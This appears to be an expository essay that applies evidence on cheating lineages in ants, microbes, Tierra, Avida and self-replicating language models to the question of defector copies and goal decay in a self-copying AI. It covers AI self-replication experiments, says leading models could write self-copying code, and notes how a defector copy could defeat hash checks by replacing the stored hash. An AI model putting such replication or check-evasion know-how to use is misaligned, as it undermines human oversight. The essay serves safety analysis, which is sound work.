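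But the close relationship between parasite and host is part of the danger. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, a 2025 review, argues that close relatives of a social species are well placed to "crack the code" of its colonies. A defector among an AI's copies would be even better placed, because it would start with everything a loyal copy knows about how copies recognise one another.

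### A cheating lineage in an ant

The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus* has no queens. Every normal female reproduces without mating, laying eggs while young and working when older. Some colonies also contain larger ants that have more egg-producing tissue and do almost nothing except lay eggs. In *Cheater genotypes in the parthenogenetic ant Pristomyrmex punctatus*, Dobata, Sasaki and colleagues (2008) used genetic markers to show that some of these large ants were well-fed members of the same families, while others belonged to a separate lineage made up entirely of large ants. This lineage had arisen within the species and appeared in several colonies whose other members had different genes.

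Selection within a colony favors the cheats because they lay more eggs than the workers, but selection between colonies works against them because colonies with more cheats raise fewer young. The cheats avoid declining along with the colonies they damage by moving to new ones, as transmissible cancers survive the death of a host by spreading to others. *Persistence of the single lineage of transmissible 'social cancer'* estimates that the lineage has lasted between 200 and 9,200 generations. Even 200 generations is long enough to show that a harmful lineage can persist without destroying the population it exploits.

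A cheat can arise by using abilities its species already has. *A caste differentiation mutant elucidates the evolution of ant social parasites* (Trible, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant strain of another clonal ant in which females that would normally become workers have queen-like bodies and behaviour. They depend on the workers of normal colonies to survive, much like the queens of parasitic ant species that have lost their own workers. Ants already have the genes for developing as a queen, so a mutation can switch on many of a queen's traits together. Similarly, a changed goal could redirect abilities that an AI copy already had.

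## Laboratory experiments with cheating microbes and fungi

Researchers can watch cheats arise in microbes, which they can't do for the ancestors of animals or ants. Microbes reproduce so quickly that researchers can start a population from one cell, wait a few months for cheats to appear, and then repeat the experiment with one condition changed. They have done this with an amoeba, a fungus and a bacterium. In all three, some cells work or die so that others can reproduce.

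### Amoebae that avoid the stalk

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single cells that eat bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 of them gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a fruiting body. About 20% of the cells die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores on top of it. A lineage that puts fewer of its cells into the stalk gets more than its share of the spores.

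In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and colleagues reported an experiment in which amoebae from many lineages shared each fruiting body. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. The team started 24 lines from a single strain. In each round, a million spores hatched, fed, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. The researchers then mixed the new spores thoroughly and put a million on a fresh plate. The mixing kept relatedness low, so a new mutant nearly always had non-mutant neighbours to exploit.

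After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of the amoebae in a line could no longer form fruiting bodies on their own, and in the worst line 69% could not. Mixtures with more of these amoebae produced fewer spores.

Biologists call such amoebae obligate cheats, because they need others to exploit. Facultative cheats take more than their share when mixed with others but cooperate normally when alone, so they can take over a population without destroying its ability to form fruiting bodies. Walker and colleagues cite a search that found more than 100 genes whose loss might produce a facultative cheat.

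Sequencing the evolved lines showed that one gene, *grlG*, had mutated in 15 different ways, while no other gene had more than one mutation. In a parallel experiment, the amoebae never had the chance to form fruiting bodies, and mutants unable to form them hardly increased. This suggests that the mutants in the original experiment spread by cheating rather than by feeding better.

*Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (2010) followed mixtures of eight strains. The strains fared differently at high and low relatedness, but cheating did not account for the difference. The 2011 experiment also largely removed a disadvantage that cheats would face in the wild, because researchers collected the spores by hand. According to *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* (2024), fruiting bodies that contain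 obligate cheats have shorter stalks and probably work less well.

### Why a single founder helps

Strassmann and Queller found no obligate cheats among more than 2,000 wild strains, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*. They say this is because the amoebae in a wild fruiting body are usually close relatives, and often all descend from one cell.

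The number of spores that start each group can determine whether cheats spread. Suppose one spore in ten is a cheat, cheats leave twice as many spores as cooperators in the same group, and a group of only cheats produces a tenth as many spores as a group of only cooperators. If every group starts from a large, well-mixed sample, each contains 10% cheats, and their share rises to 18% in one round. If every group starts from one spore, a tenth of the groups contain only cheats, which have no cooperators to exploit, and the cheats' share of all spores falls to about 1%.

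The population contains the same amount of variation whether its groups are mixed or each grow from a single founder. In the mixed groups, all of the variation is within groups, where selection favours cheats. When each group grows from a single founder, as a body grows from one cell, the variation is between groups, where selection works against cheats. In the Price equation, this moves the variation from the within-group selection term to the between-group term.

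New cheats can still arise by mutation as a group grows. To find out how often, Strassmann, Queller and their student Sara Fox kept 90 lines of amoebae for almost 1,000 generations. They repeatedly let each line grow into a visible patch, then moved one randomly chosen amoeba to a fresh plate. None of the lines lost the ability to form fruiting bodies. With no losses in roughly 90,000 chances, the rate of such losses is very likely below one in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that a group descended from one amoeba could go through 100 generations or more before cheats became a problem, and 100 doublings would produce far more cells than a blue whale has.

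That study measured mutation, and its conclusion about single founders came from a calculation. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017), in *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?*, tested a looser bottleneck directly. They used 24 plates to represent bodies and started each with 99% ordinary amoebae and 1% obligate cheats. On half the plates, the amoebae grew outwards from the centre, which kept relatives together. On the other half, the researchers spread them evenly. To start the next plate, they took spores from either one spot or 16 spots.

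After five rounds of growth, cheats had not spread where both growth and transfer kept relatives together, but had spread where neither did. They increased most where the amoebae grew outwards, which kept relatives together, but the spores were taken from many spots, which mixed them. This cheat also multiplied faster than its ancestor, which gave it an advantage as the amoebae spread across the plate. Keeping relatives together can therefore stop a variant that depends on exploiting its neighbours and still help one that simply grows faster, like the fast AI copies in the earlier example.

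### A fungus that stops making connections

The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* grows as threads that branch and fuse into a network. Its nuclei, which carry the DNA, can move through the network. Some threads gather food, while others rise into the air and produce spores.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared eight lines of a normal strain with eight of a mutant whose threads cannot fuse. Twice a week they moved 1% of the spores to a fresh tube, for 31 transfers, or about 205 generations. In the normal strain, the young colonies fused into one, so nuclei from many spores competed inside it. In the mutant, each spore grew into a separate colony.

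Spore production did not change significantly in the mutant lines. It fell in all eight normal lines, on average to a third of the ancestor's. Every normal line contained at least one type that produced fewer spores on its own, and most of these types took more than their share when mixed with the ancestor. The researchers continued the normal lines for ten more transfers. Cheats took over one line completely, but in the other seven they coexisted with cooperators at 5% to 38% of the population.

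Every nucleus in both treatments had passed through a single spore at each transfer, but this did not protect the normal lines, because their colonies fused afterwards. AI copies might likewise lose the benefit of starting from a master copy if they later merged their memories.

Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues (2021), in *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*, later sequenced the cheats. The cheats in all eight lines had mutations in genes needed for fusion, and in six lines the gene was *soft*. A colony without a working *soft* gene hardly ever starts a fusion, but normal neighbours still fuse with it. Its nuclei then draw on the shared network while contributing less to it, and more of them end up in spores.

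A single mutation, the deletion of *soft*, was enough to turn a normal strain into a cheat. Cheats lose their advantage once they exceed about 30% of the population, because the network then breaks into pieces and patches with few cheats produce more spores. This probably explains why cheats rarely took over.

The discovery makes the mutant lines' steady spore production in the 2016 comparison weaker evidence that fusion matters. Those lines had a broken *soft* gene from the start, so they could not evolve the most common form of cheating. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which the cheats had no advantage over strains they could not successfully fuse with. Even without fusion, three of the eight mutant lines contained types that produced few spores, and after 41 transfers these made up 10%, 28% and 53% of their lines. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that these types may have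 lived partly on enzymes that leaked from their neighbours.

Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues suspect that laboratories often select for such cheats by accident when they keep a culture alive through repeated transfers. Restarting the culture from frozen stock, which serves as a master copy, would avoid this.

### Crashes and a recovery in bacteria

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a fruiting body, but only a small minority become spores. Some strains produce few or no spores on their own because they do not make the necessary chemical signals. In a mixed group, they use the signals of other cells and produce more than their share of the spores.

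In 2001 and 2002, Fiegna and Velicer mixed three such cheats, one at a time, with cooperators. Each cheat began as 1% of the population, and the mixtures went through five cycles of growth and starvation. *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's summary of the work, reports that some cheats and cooperators coexisted. In other cases, the cheats became so common that the population crashed, and the crash could wipe out the cheats while cooperators survived.

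It is less clear how often whole populations died out. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that most of the mixed populations did. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) reports only that crashes and extinctions happened in some cases.

After one crash, a cheat evolved back into a cooperator. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* reports that 14 mutations separated this cheat from its cooperative ancestor, and that a change to one more letter of its DNA restored its ability to form spores. The new strain, which the researchers named Phoenix, replaced the original cooperator and was immune to exploitation by the cheat it had evolved from.

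Phoenix succeeded because starvation favours any strain that can make spores by itself. A collapse among an AI's copies might likewise favour copies that could work together again, but not necessarily those that still had the original goal.

Cooperators can also evolve resistance without a population crash. Manhes and Velicer repeatedly mixed cooperative bacteria with a cheat they kept from evolving, and the cooperators evolved to suppress it, as Infection Control Today reported in 2011. A cheat that could evolve in response might have been harder to suppress.

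A newer *Myxococcus* experiment complicates the case for bottlenecks. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) took eight lines through ten life cycles, moving 1% of the cells to the next cycle in four lines and 15% in the other four. They then examined one population from each treatment in detail. The cells from the 1% population all produced about as many spores as their ancestor. In the 15% population, some cells produced few spores when alone and exploited those that produced more.

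But the narrower bottleneck did not preserve every kind of cooperation. *Myxococcus* cells also help one another to kill prey and to emerge from spores, and the 1% population became worse at both. In the strain the researchers tested, none of the 1% population's spores had germinated after four hours, compared with practically all of the 15% population's. Even the 1% transfer moved about 100,000 cells, far more than a single founder. In the team's computer model, the result depended on how much cooperating reduced a cell's fitness and how widely cells shared the benefits, not on the size of the bottleneck.

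### A model in which cheats help cooperators

In most of these experiments, cheaters lowered the group's output. *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation* (Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which cooperators cannot survive without cheaters.

The model contains many groups. Cheats reproduce up to four times as fast as cooperators, and a group splits in two when it is full. At most one group dies in each time step, and the probability of a death doesn't depend on the number of groups. If that probability is 50%, the average risk to each group is 5% when there are 10 groups and 1% when there are 50. A group with more cooperators is less likely to be the one that dies.

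In a harsh environment, cooperators alone multiply too slowly to reach a safe number of groups, and they die out. Cheats multiply fast enough to fill the available space, which lowers the risk for every group, and groups of cooperators then replace the cheats. The stronger the cooperators' advantage, the faster the cheats have to reproduce to form enough groups before the cooperators displace them.

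The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulation of bacteria living in a film on a surface. Cooperators produce a glue that protects their neighbours, but they divide only a fifth as fast as cells that don't produce it. A single non-producer founded a lasting colony in 72 of 100 trials, while a single glue-producer did so in 19. When one glue-producer appeared in an established colony that had none, its descendants took over in 99 of 100 trials.

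The result depends on how cooperation works. If cooperation reduces a group's risk of dying without shifting that risk to other groups, cooperators do not need the cheats. If the environment has room for too few groups, the cooperators replace the cheats and then the whole population dies out. The model's cheats grow just as fast without cooperators to exploit, so they are more like pioneers than like the obligate cheats in the experiments. Because cooperators win by outlasting other groups, a singleton has little reason under this model to tolerate defectors.

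### What a single AI population lacks

Selection against cheats requires groups that can fail and others that can replace them. *Life cycles fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014) describes an experiment with both. Researchers divided 120 small cultures of *Pseudomonas* bacteria into 15 populations of eight lines. When a line failed to complete its life cycle, they replaced it with a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population. About five of the eight lines in each population failed in every generation.

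Even a single tube can hold many groups. According to Bastiaans and colleagues' figures, each tube of fungus received about two million spores, so in the lines whose colonies could not fuse, up to two million separate colonies competed to supply the spores for the next tube.

A singleton would have no such competing groups. Suppose 10% of its copies were defectors and it restarted everything from one running copy chosen at random. It would have a 90% chance of removing every defector and a 10% chance of making every copy a defector, so the expected share of defectors would still be 10%. Similarly, Fox's amoebae had a random founder each time and no competition between lines, so all but the most severe mutations could become permanent. A single founder would protect the AI only if it had a reliable way to choose a loyal one, which the microbes in these experiments never had to do.

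## Experiments with self-copying programs and language models

Self-copying programs are software, as an AI's copies would be, so researchers can read every instruction in them and see what changed when a cheat appeared. The early experiments used tiny programs that did little except reproduce, but experiments from November 2026 used language models.

### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, the simulated world to which Yudkowsky compared a degenerating AI, began each run with one program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The biologist Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, gave the programs a shared memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program ran briefly in turn. When the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that had produced errors. It also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, according to Ray's *An Approach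 to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), so between one copy in 12 and one in 31 contained a copying error.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit could start a lineage of parasites. The original program measured its own length by searching for markers at its beginning and end. A mutation could make the marker in front of its copying routine match the end marker. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, because Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another's code but not from running it. On Ray's laptop, such parasites typically appeared in less than an hour.

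The parasites did not take over completely, because as their hosts became rare, fewer parasites had a copying routine within reach, and the hosts recovered. In some runs, 79-instruction programs evolved that the parasites could not exploit, and later a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could exploit them. Other programs reset the processor of any parasite that ran their code, so that it copied them instead of the parasite. These programs drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives, in which programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours. Close relatedness helped this cooperation to evolve, but cheats of 27 instructions soon invaded by placing themselves between the neighbours.

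Two of Ray's populations died out after their programs grew about tenfold while the error rate per instruction stayed the same. Ray suggests that hardly any program could still produce accurate copies, as the error threshold would predict.

Setting the mutation rate to zero did not necessarily stop evolution either. Parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code from one program to another, so Ray also had to require accurate reproduction when he wanted a population to stay the same. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random programs that could not copy themselves. Self-copying programs arose as these programs altered themselves and one another, even without random mutations. A reply, *BFF* (2026), found that random mutation alone produces self-copying programs at least as easily, but that they spread through the population only if programs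 interact. An AI that checked every new copy for errors would therefore still need to control how its copies change one another.

Useful changes probably arise by accident more easily in Tierra than in ordinary software. Ray designed Tierra's programming language to tolerate mutations, because a random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks the program. Tierra's programs also had no task except reproduction. The smallest needed only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original program, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. If the original had carried instructions for another task, selection for fast copying would probably have removed those too.

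### Mutation rates and working cells in Avida

Avida is a similar system in which programs can earn extra processing speed by performing calculations. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) used it to compare the mutation rate best for a population in the long run with the rate that selection produces. Over about 15,000 generations, populations of 100-instruction programs adapted best with an average of 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the researchers let the rate evolve, it ended up orders of magnitude lower, whether it had started above or below the best value.

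The reason is that harmful mutations reduce a lineage's numbers immediately, while useful ones may take many generations to appear. The researchers tested this by mixing two types of program that were identical except that one had the mutation rate that worked best in the long term and the other never mutated, so it could not improve. In all 50 trials, the type that never mutated drove the other extinct in fewer than 40 generations.

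Selection does not always favour such accuracy. In a simplified version of Avida where useful changes were easy to reach, mutation rates evolved close to the rate that was best in the long term. So if one easily reached change were enough to make a defector, an error-prone lineage might produce one before more accurate lineages replaced it.

A program's work can also introduce errors into its code, even if copying does not. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues built a version of Avida in which most calculations damaged the code of the program that performed them. The programs lived in 400 groups of up to 25. Each group grew from one program and reproduced by sending a single program to found a new group, but it needed the results of calculations to do so. Any program could make itself and its descendants ineligible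 to be founders.

When calculations did an intermediate amount of damage, the programs evolved a division of labour that resembles germline segregation. About 72% of the programs in a group became ineligible, and these did 99% of the damaging work. Each performed about 64 damaging calculations on average, while an eligible program performed fewer than one and so kept its code nearly intact. Programs gained little from the division when calculations did very little damage, and the division could not begin to evolve when they did too much.

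The researchers then created defectors by deleting the instruction that barred working programs from founding new groups. The defectors became more common at first because they could found groups again. But those groups inherited the damage from the defectors' work and did badly, and the defectors eventually died out. An AI with an idle master copy would have the same division of labour, but not the competition between groups that removed the defectors.

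### How a language model can reproduce

The obvious way for a language model to copy itself is to duplicate its weight file, but this copies it exactly and gives selection nothing to act on. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore tested ways of reproducing that let errors in. Most of the experiments used models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, small enough to train a new one for every birth. The main method is a cycle:

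1. A model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes a text, which serves as its genome.
2. A surrounding system, which Hintze calls the box, runs this text as a computer program.
3. The program builds a new model with random weights and trains it to write the same text in response to the same prompt.
4. The box gives the new model the prompt, and the cycle begins again.

The cycle uses the text both as instructions for building the offspring and as information that the offspring inherits. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed this arrangement for self-reproducing machines, and cells use DNA in a similar way.

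Copying errors arise because the language model assigns a probability to every possible next character, and the box picks one at random according to those probabilities. Errors are rare when the model has memorised its genome well and become more frequent as memorisation gets worse. A mistake is heritable because the next model trains on the altered text.

The models depend on the host computer to run their code and supply computing power. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that programs in systems like Tierra likewise copy a description of themselves but not the machinery that produces them. An AI's copies would also share machinery that they did not build, and the AI could use it to control reproduction from outside the copies.

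Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, wrote the first genome. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring genomes were exact copies. The rest all failed, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. One mistake made the program save the new model under a name that the box did not recognise. To show that mutations could be inherited, Hintze added comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same mistake.

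Hintze also asked other language models to write a self-copying genome. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized models with freely available weights. None of the 18 smaller models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. So many of the most capable models can already design a simple replicator, although none of them copied itself in this way.

### From 5.5% to 92% accuracy

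The first genome copied itself too well for selection to improve it much, so Hintze prepared one that copied itself less well. It had 48 short lines, called genes, that together set features of the training such as the size of the new model and how fast it learned. Damage to one gene changed the training a little without breaking the program. At the start, only about 5.5% of offspring genomes were exact copies.

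Each of the 100 models in the population had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the original model used 15.6 trillion, and each offspring genome used one trillion more, so the original could produce 24 offspring. The next population was 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring. A lineage could grow either by using fewer operations for training, which left more for offspring, or by producing more working offspring.

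After 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen to 92%. If the errors were independent, the number of errors per genome fell from about 2.9 to 0.08. The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 models could reproduce in each generation.

Two mutations accounted for the improvement. Each disabled two genes by deleting the line break between them, which left a merged line that the program could not read. The first mutation made the model larger. Of the 21 offspring of the model that carried it, 12 were exact copies, compared with two of 24 for the original. The second made the model learn faster and raised the figure to 21 of 25. All 88 working models in the final generation had inherited both mutations.

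This is cumulative selection, but it was far faster than in the earlier worked example because errors were extremely common and each mutation brought a very large advantage. Neither would be true of a singleton that copied itself with one error in a billion. The experiment also followed only one population under these rules, so it shows that selection can improve such a model, but not how reliably.

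### A population that selected itself to death

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little computation their training required, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant appeared whose genes no longer worked, so it hardly trained its new model and used extremely little computation. It accounted for 99 of the 100 parents drawn in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, so the population died out in generation 18.

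The mutant left no lasting descendants, so natural selection alone would not have favoured it. It spread because the rule for choosing parents counted training that used few resources as success. A singleton that decided which copies to duplicate would also need a rule for choosing them, and a poor one could do more damage in a single step than a long series of copying errors.

The run illustrates how quickly a bad measure can fill a population with copies that do nothing. It doesn't show how likely a singleton is to choose such a measure, since a capable AI would presumably notice those copies.

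### What happens to things that nothing selects for

A third set of experiments followed three single lineages for over 100 steps each, and two of them for 300. At each step, Hintze continued with the best of several offspring. The lineages carried different material in their genomes, and only one lineage's material affected which offspring survived.

One genome contained 100 facts written as questions and answers, such as the capital of France. Hintze selected for reproduction that was accurate and used few resources, but not for preserving the facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them had changed, mostly in the question. One changed fact now began "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" but still had the answer "tennis". The model could answer 84 of the original questions, so at least ten of the changed facts were still usable. At this rate, half the facts would have changed after about 690 steps.

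Another genome contained an abridged short story in which a chess-playing machine kills its inventor. The story lost its title and some of its words, and two deletions helped shorten it from 2,141 characters to 1,282. Later copies needed less computation because of these deletions. Selection can therefore favour removing something useless to a replicator, rather than merely fail to preserve it. Over the same 300 steps, the amount of computation per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates different words in a text, because it could memorise one fixed text without it.

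In the remaining lineage, the material did affect survival. The genome contained 64 letters that controlled a simulated player, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The original player got 47.5% of the trials right, about as well as chance, and by step 107 its descendant got all of them right. The player improved largely because the training program was designed to vary the 64 letters while keeping the rest of the genome stable. On average, 16 of a model's 20 offspring were identical to it outside those letters.

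Hintze selected for performance in the game and the ability to reproduce, but not for efficiency or an intact mechanism for varying the letters, and both got worse even in this successful lineage. At step 2, a mutation caused many later models to train for longer than necessary, which doubled the computation needed for a copy. At step 97, the mechanism that varied the letters damaged itself and could no longer produce three of the 12 letters it was meant to use.

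An AI's original goal could decay in the same way, even without defectors, if the AI chose which copies to duplicate by how well they performed their tasks. The lineage of a copy with a slightly garbled goal might become common by chance, even if it had no tendency to spread faster than the rest, so removing fast-spreading copies would not prevent the decay.

The speed of the decay depends on how often errors affect the goal. In the fact experiment, about one fact in 1,000 changed at each step. If each copying had a one-in-a-billion chance of changing the goal, as in the earlier worked example, the goal would take nearly 700 million generations to change in half of all lineages, or 1.9 million years at one generation a day. Decay is therefore a minor danger for exact copies, but it could be a serious one for copies that change often through learning.

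In the fact experiment, a model trained only on its genome could reproduce all 100 facts as text but could not answer any questions about them, so Hintze had to add separate training on the questions. Similarly, an AI's copies might pass on a perfect written statement of the original goal even if it has little effect on what they do, and comparing the text would not reveal the problem.

Hintze ends the paper with a note asking any AI that reads it not to make itself evolve, because after enough generations its lineage "would [...] no longer be you". An AI with a goal it wanted to preserve would have its own reason to take this advice.

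### Populations that switched off their own mutations

In the experiments described so far, the inherited text determined how to train the weights. Hintze next used the weights as the genome. Each model wrote a short program that copied its weights into a new model and changed a few of them at random. The new model inherited the altered weights but not the program, so it wrote its own and could reproduce only if that program worked. Success in the falling-block game raised a model's chance of becoming a parent.

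Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Each population had 100 models with 10,761 weights each. On average, copying changed about one weight per model at the highest rate and about one per 31 models at the lowest.

None of the populations adapted very far. They began with players that got half the trials right and reached averages of 57% to 60%, though the best population reached 77%. Meanwhile, at the three lower mutation rates, the share of models that could still reproduce fell from about 90% to between 26% and 75%. At the highest rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, half of them by about generation 1,330. Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful changes build up faster than selection can remove them.

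Twelve other populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped changing. In nearly all their working models, the program now had a "#" partway through the line that altered the weights. Python ignores anything after "#" on a line, so the program copied the weights exactly. The 12 populations arrived at this change independently, all with the same two characters.

Models that copied themselves exactly spread because mutations broke none of their offspring, not because they aimed to protect themselves from mutation. Once they had taken over a population, no new variants appeared and evolution stopped. Living things never reach a mutation rate of zero, partly because copying more accurately takes energy and time.

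Hintze tried to prevent freezing by barring any model identical to its parent from reproducing. All 80 populations under this rule died out, either because of meltdown or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

Freezing is therefore possible, but it happened in only 12 of the 400 original populations, all at the mutation rate where errors did the most damage. Together with the Avida contests, this result supports the idea that selection can favour exact copying strongly enough to end evolution. It does not show that evolution would end before defectors appeared, and a population of defectors could freeze too.

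### Teaching a larger model's offspring

The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an existing language model with 600 million weights. It is small by modern standards but can write ordinary text and answer questions. Its original training used 36 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), far too many for Hintze to repeat that training for every offspring. Instead, the parent model generated a large sample of text, and a child model that started with random weights trained to match the parent's predictions for each token. The child also trained to write the genome, which contained the program for repeating the process.

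With two billion tokens of teaching, the child copied the genome well. Thirteen of 16 offspring genomes worked, and 11 were exact copies. But the child had learned much less of what its parent could do.

| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Success on easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |
| Success on medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Success on hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

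On seven standard tests, the child recovered 36% of the parent's advantage over guessing. It kept half of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest and only a quarter of the others, so the losses were not random. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. A genome from a less-trained child produced a grandchild, but the grandchild had learned from only 100 million tokens and had no working offspring.

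Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite von Neumann's suggestion that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equal or better ones. Hintze's child model falls short of its parent, partly because the budget was small. Making it took about two days on a data-centre chip, which would cost $100 to $200 to rent for that time, or three days on a consumer graphics card. Hintze estimates that a child with about two thirds of its parent's knowledge would take 10 to 16 days, and 100 such children about four and a half years on one graphics card.

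Those figures make it unlikely that hobbyists will soon breed capable language models in this way, but they are weak evidence about what a singleton with enormous computing power could do. It is also unclear how much further training would help. On the standard tests, a curve that levels off when the child has recovered about 41% of its parent's advantage fits the results about as well as a straight line that keeps rising. An AI trying to make an identical copy of itself would in any case duplicate its weights instead of teaching a new model.

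Teaching is more relevant to successors. The child learned the genome almost perfectly because it practised that exact text repeatedly, but it picked up general knowledge only from examples. If an AI trained a successor in the same way, the successor might repeat the original goal word for word but lack some of the knowledge needed to pursue it. This would be a particular concern in uncommon situations, because a child is most likely to lose what its parent knew least well.

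### Exact copying or adaptation

If exact copies of a singleton outcompete inexact ones, as in the frozen populations, selection can help keep the original goal unchanged. But if the singleton lets its copies pass on what they learn, any part of the goal that its tests fail to cover can decay, as the facts did.

The lineage that learned the block game suggests a compromise in which one part of a copy can vary while the rest stays fixed. The parts are easy to tell apart in a 64-letter player, but an AI's goals and skills may both depend on the same weights, which would make it much harder to change one without affecting the other.

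The experiments do not test whether copies with a common goal would turn against it. Hintze's models had no common goal, and they did not inspect or suppress one another. Almost all of them were also far too small to understand their situation. A capable AI could compare its copies and anticipate and repair failures, but its copies could use the same abilities to hide changes. The rates of decay and extinction in these experiments are therefore not estimates for a singleton.

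A model could copy its weights exactly and then train the copy further on a collection of text that it inherits and alters. This method might best combine accuracy with adaptation, but Hintze did not test it.

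## How accurately computers copy

Hintze's language models passed on errors because they wrote out their genomes from memory. An AI that duplicated its weight file directly would make far fewer errors. An error would produce a defector only if it escaped every check and left a copy that still worked but spread at the expense of the original goal.

### Detecting and correcting errors

A computer stores a file as bits, each either 0 or 1, and the simplest error flips one bit to the other value. To detect this, the computer can add a parity bit to a group of bits, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The group 1011001 has four 1s, so its parity bit is 0. If one bit later flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the computer can detect the error but not locate it. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the check misses both errors.

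With more parity bits, the computer can also repair the damage. For example, it can arrange 16 bits in a four-by-four grid and add a parity bit for every row and column. If one of the 16 bits flips, its row and column become odd, and the computer can flip back the bit where they cross. Engineers call these schemes error-correcting codes. The codes used in computer memory are more compact, typically adding eight bits to every 64, and they correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, point out that three wrong bits in a group can go undetected, and that some cloud providers leave the codes off by default because they take up memory and slow it down.

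A cryptographic hash checks a whole file at once. It is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, often 256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one bit gives a completely different one. An AI could use it like this:

1. Calculate the hash of the original weight file and store it somewhere safe.
2. Copy the file.
3. Calculate the hash of the copy.
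4. Run the copy if the two hashes match. Otherwise, delete it and copy the file again.

A randomly damaged file has one chance in 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, of matching the original's hash. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. If each of them made one damaged copy every second for 10 billion years, there would be about 3 × 10⁶⁷ damaged copies, and the chance that any of them passed the check would be less than one in three billion. Ordinary copying errors would therefore slow the AI's copying but not make it less accurate, as long as the AI still had one intact file.

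This calculation applies only to accidental errors. A defector could get an altered file accepted if it were able to replace the stored hash or switch off the check.

### How often hardware makes mistakes

Without checks, copying errors would be fairly common. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a 2007 study at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, in which computers wrote about 97 petabytes of data over six months. The study detected 500 errors, and about 128 megabytes were permanently corrupted, or roughly one byte in a billion. If those errors account for all the damage, one occurred for every 194 terabytes written. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, so about one unchecked copy in 100 would be damaged. That is 10 million times the error rate in the earlier worked example.

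Checks find most of this damage. In a study by the storage company NetApp of 1.53 million disk drives, checksums revealed more than 400,000 errors over 41 months. Later scans of the stored data found the about 30,000 of these that the disk controllers had missed.

A file can also change after the computer has loaded it into memory. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, give typical ranges for the share of bits that are wrong:

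| Hardware | Wrong bits |
|---|---|
| Data-centre memory with error correction | 1 in a trillion to 1 in 100 billion |
| Memory on the processor chip | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million |
| The same at reduced voltage | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Systems exposed to radiation | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

These ranges are rough because they do not specify a time period. At the rates in the first row, the two-terabyte model would have between 16 and 160 wrong bits in memory even if the file on disk had no errors.

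Processors can make mistakes too. A flipped bit does no harm if no program reads it or if it does not affect the result. If it does affect the result and no check detects it, engineers call the error silent data corruption, according to teaching material from the University of Cambridge. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that occasionally gave wrong answers and otherwise seemed fine. The paper called these cores "mercurial" and reported that small changes to a program can greatly affect how often they fail.

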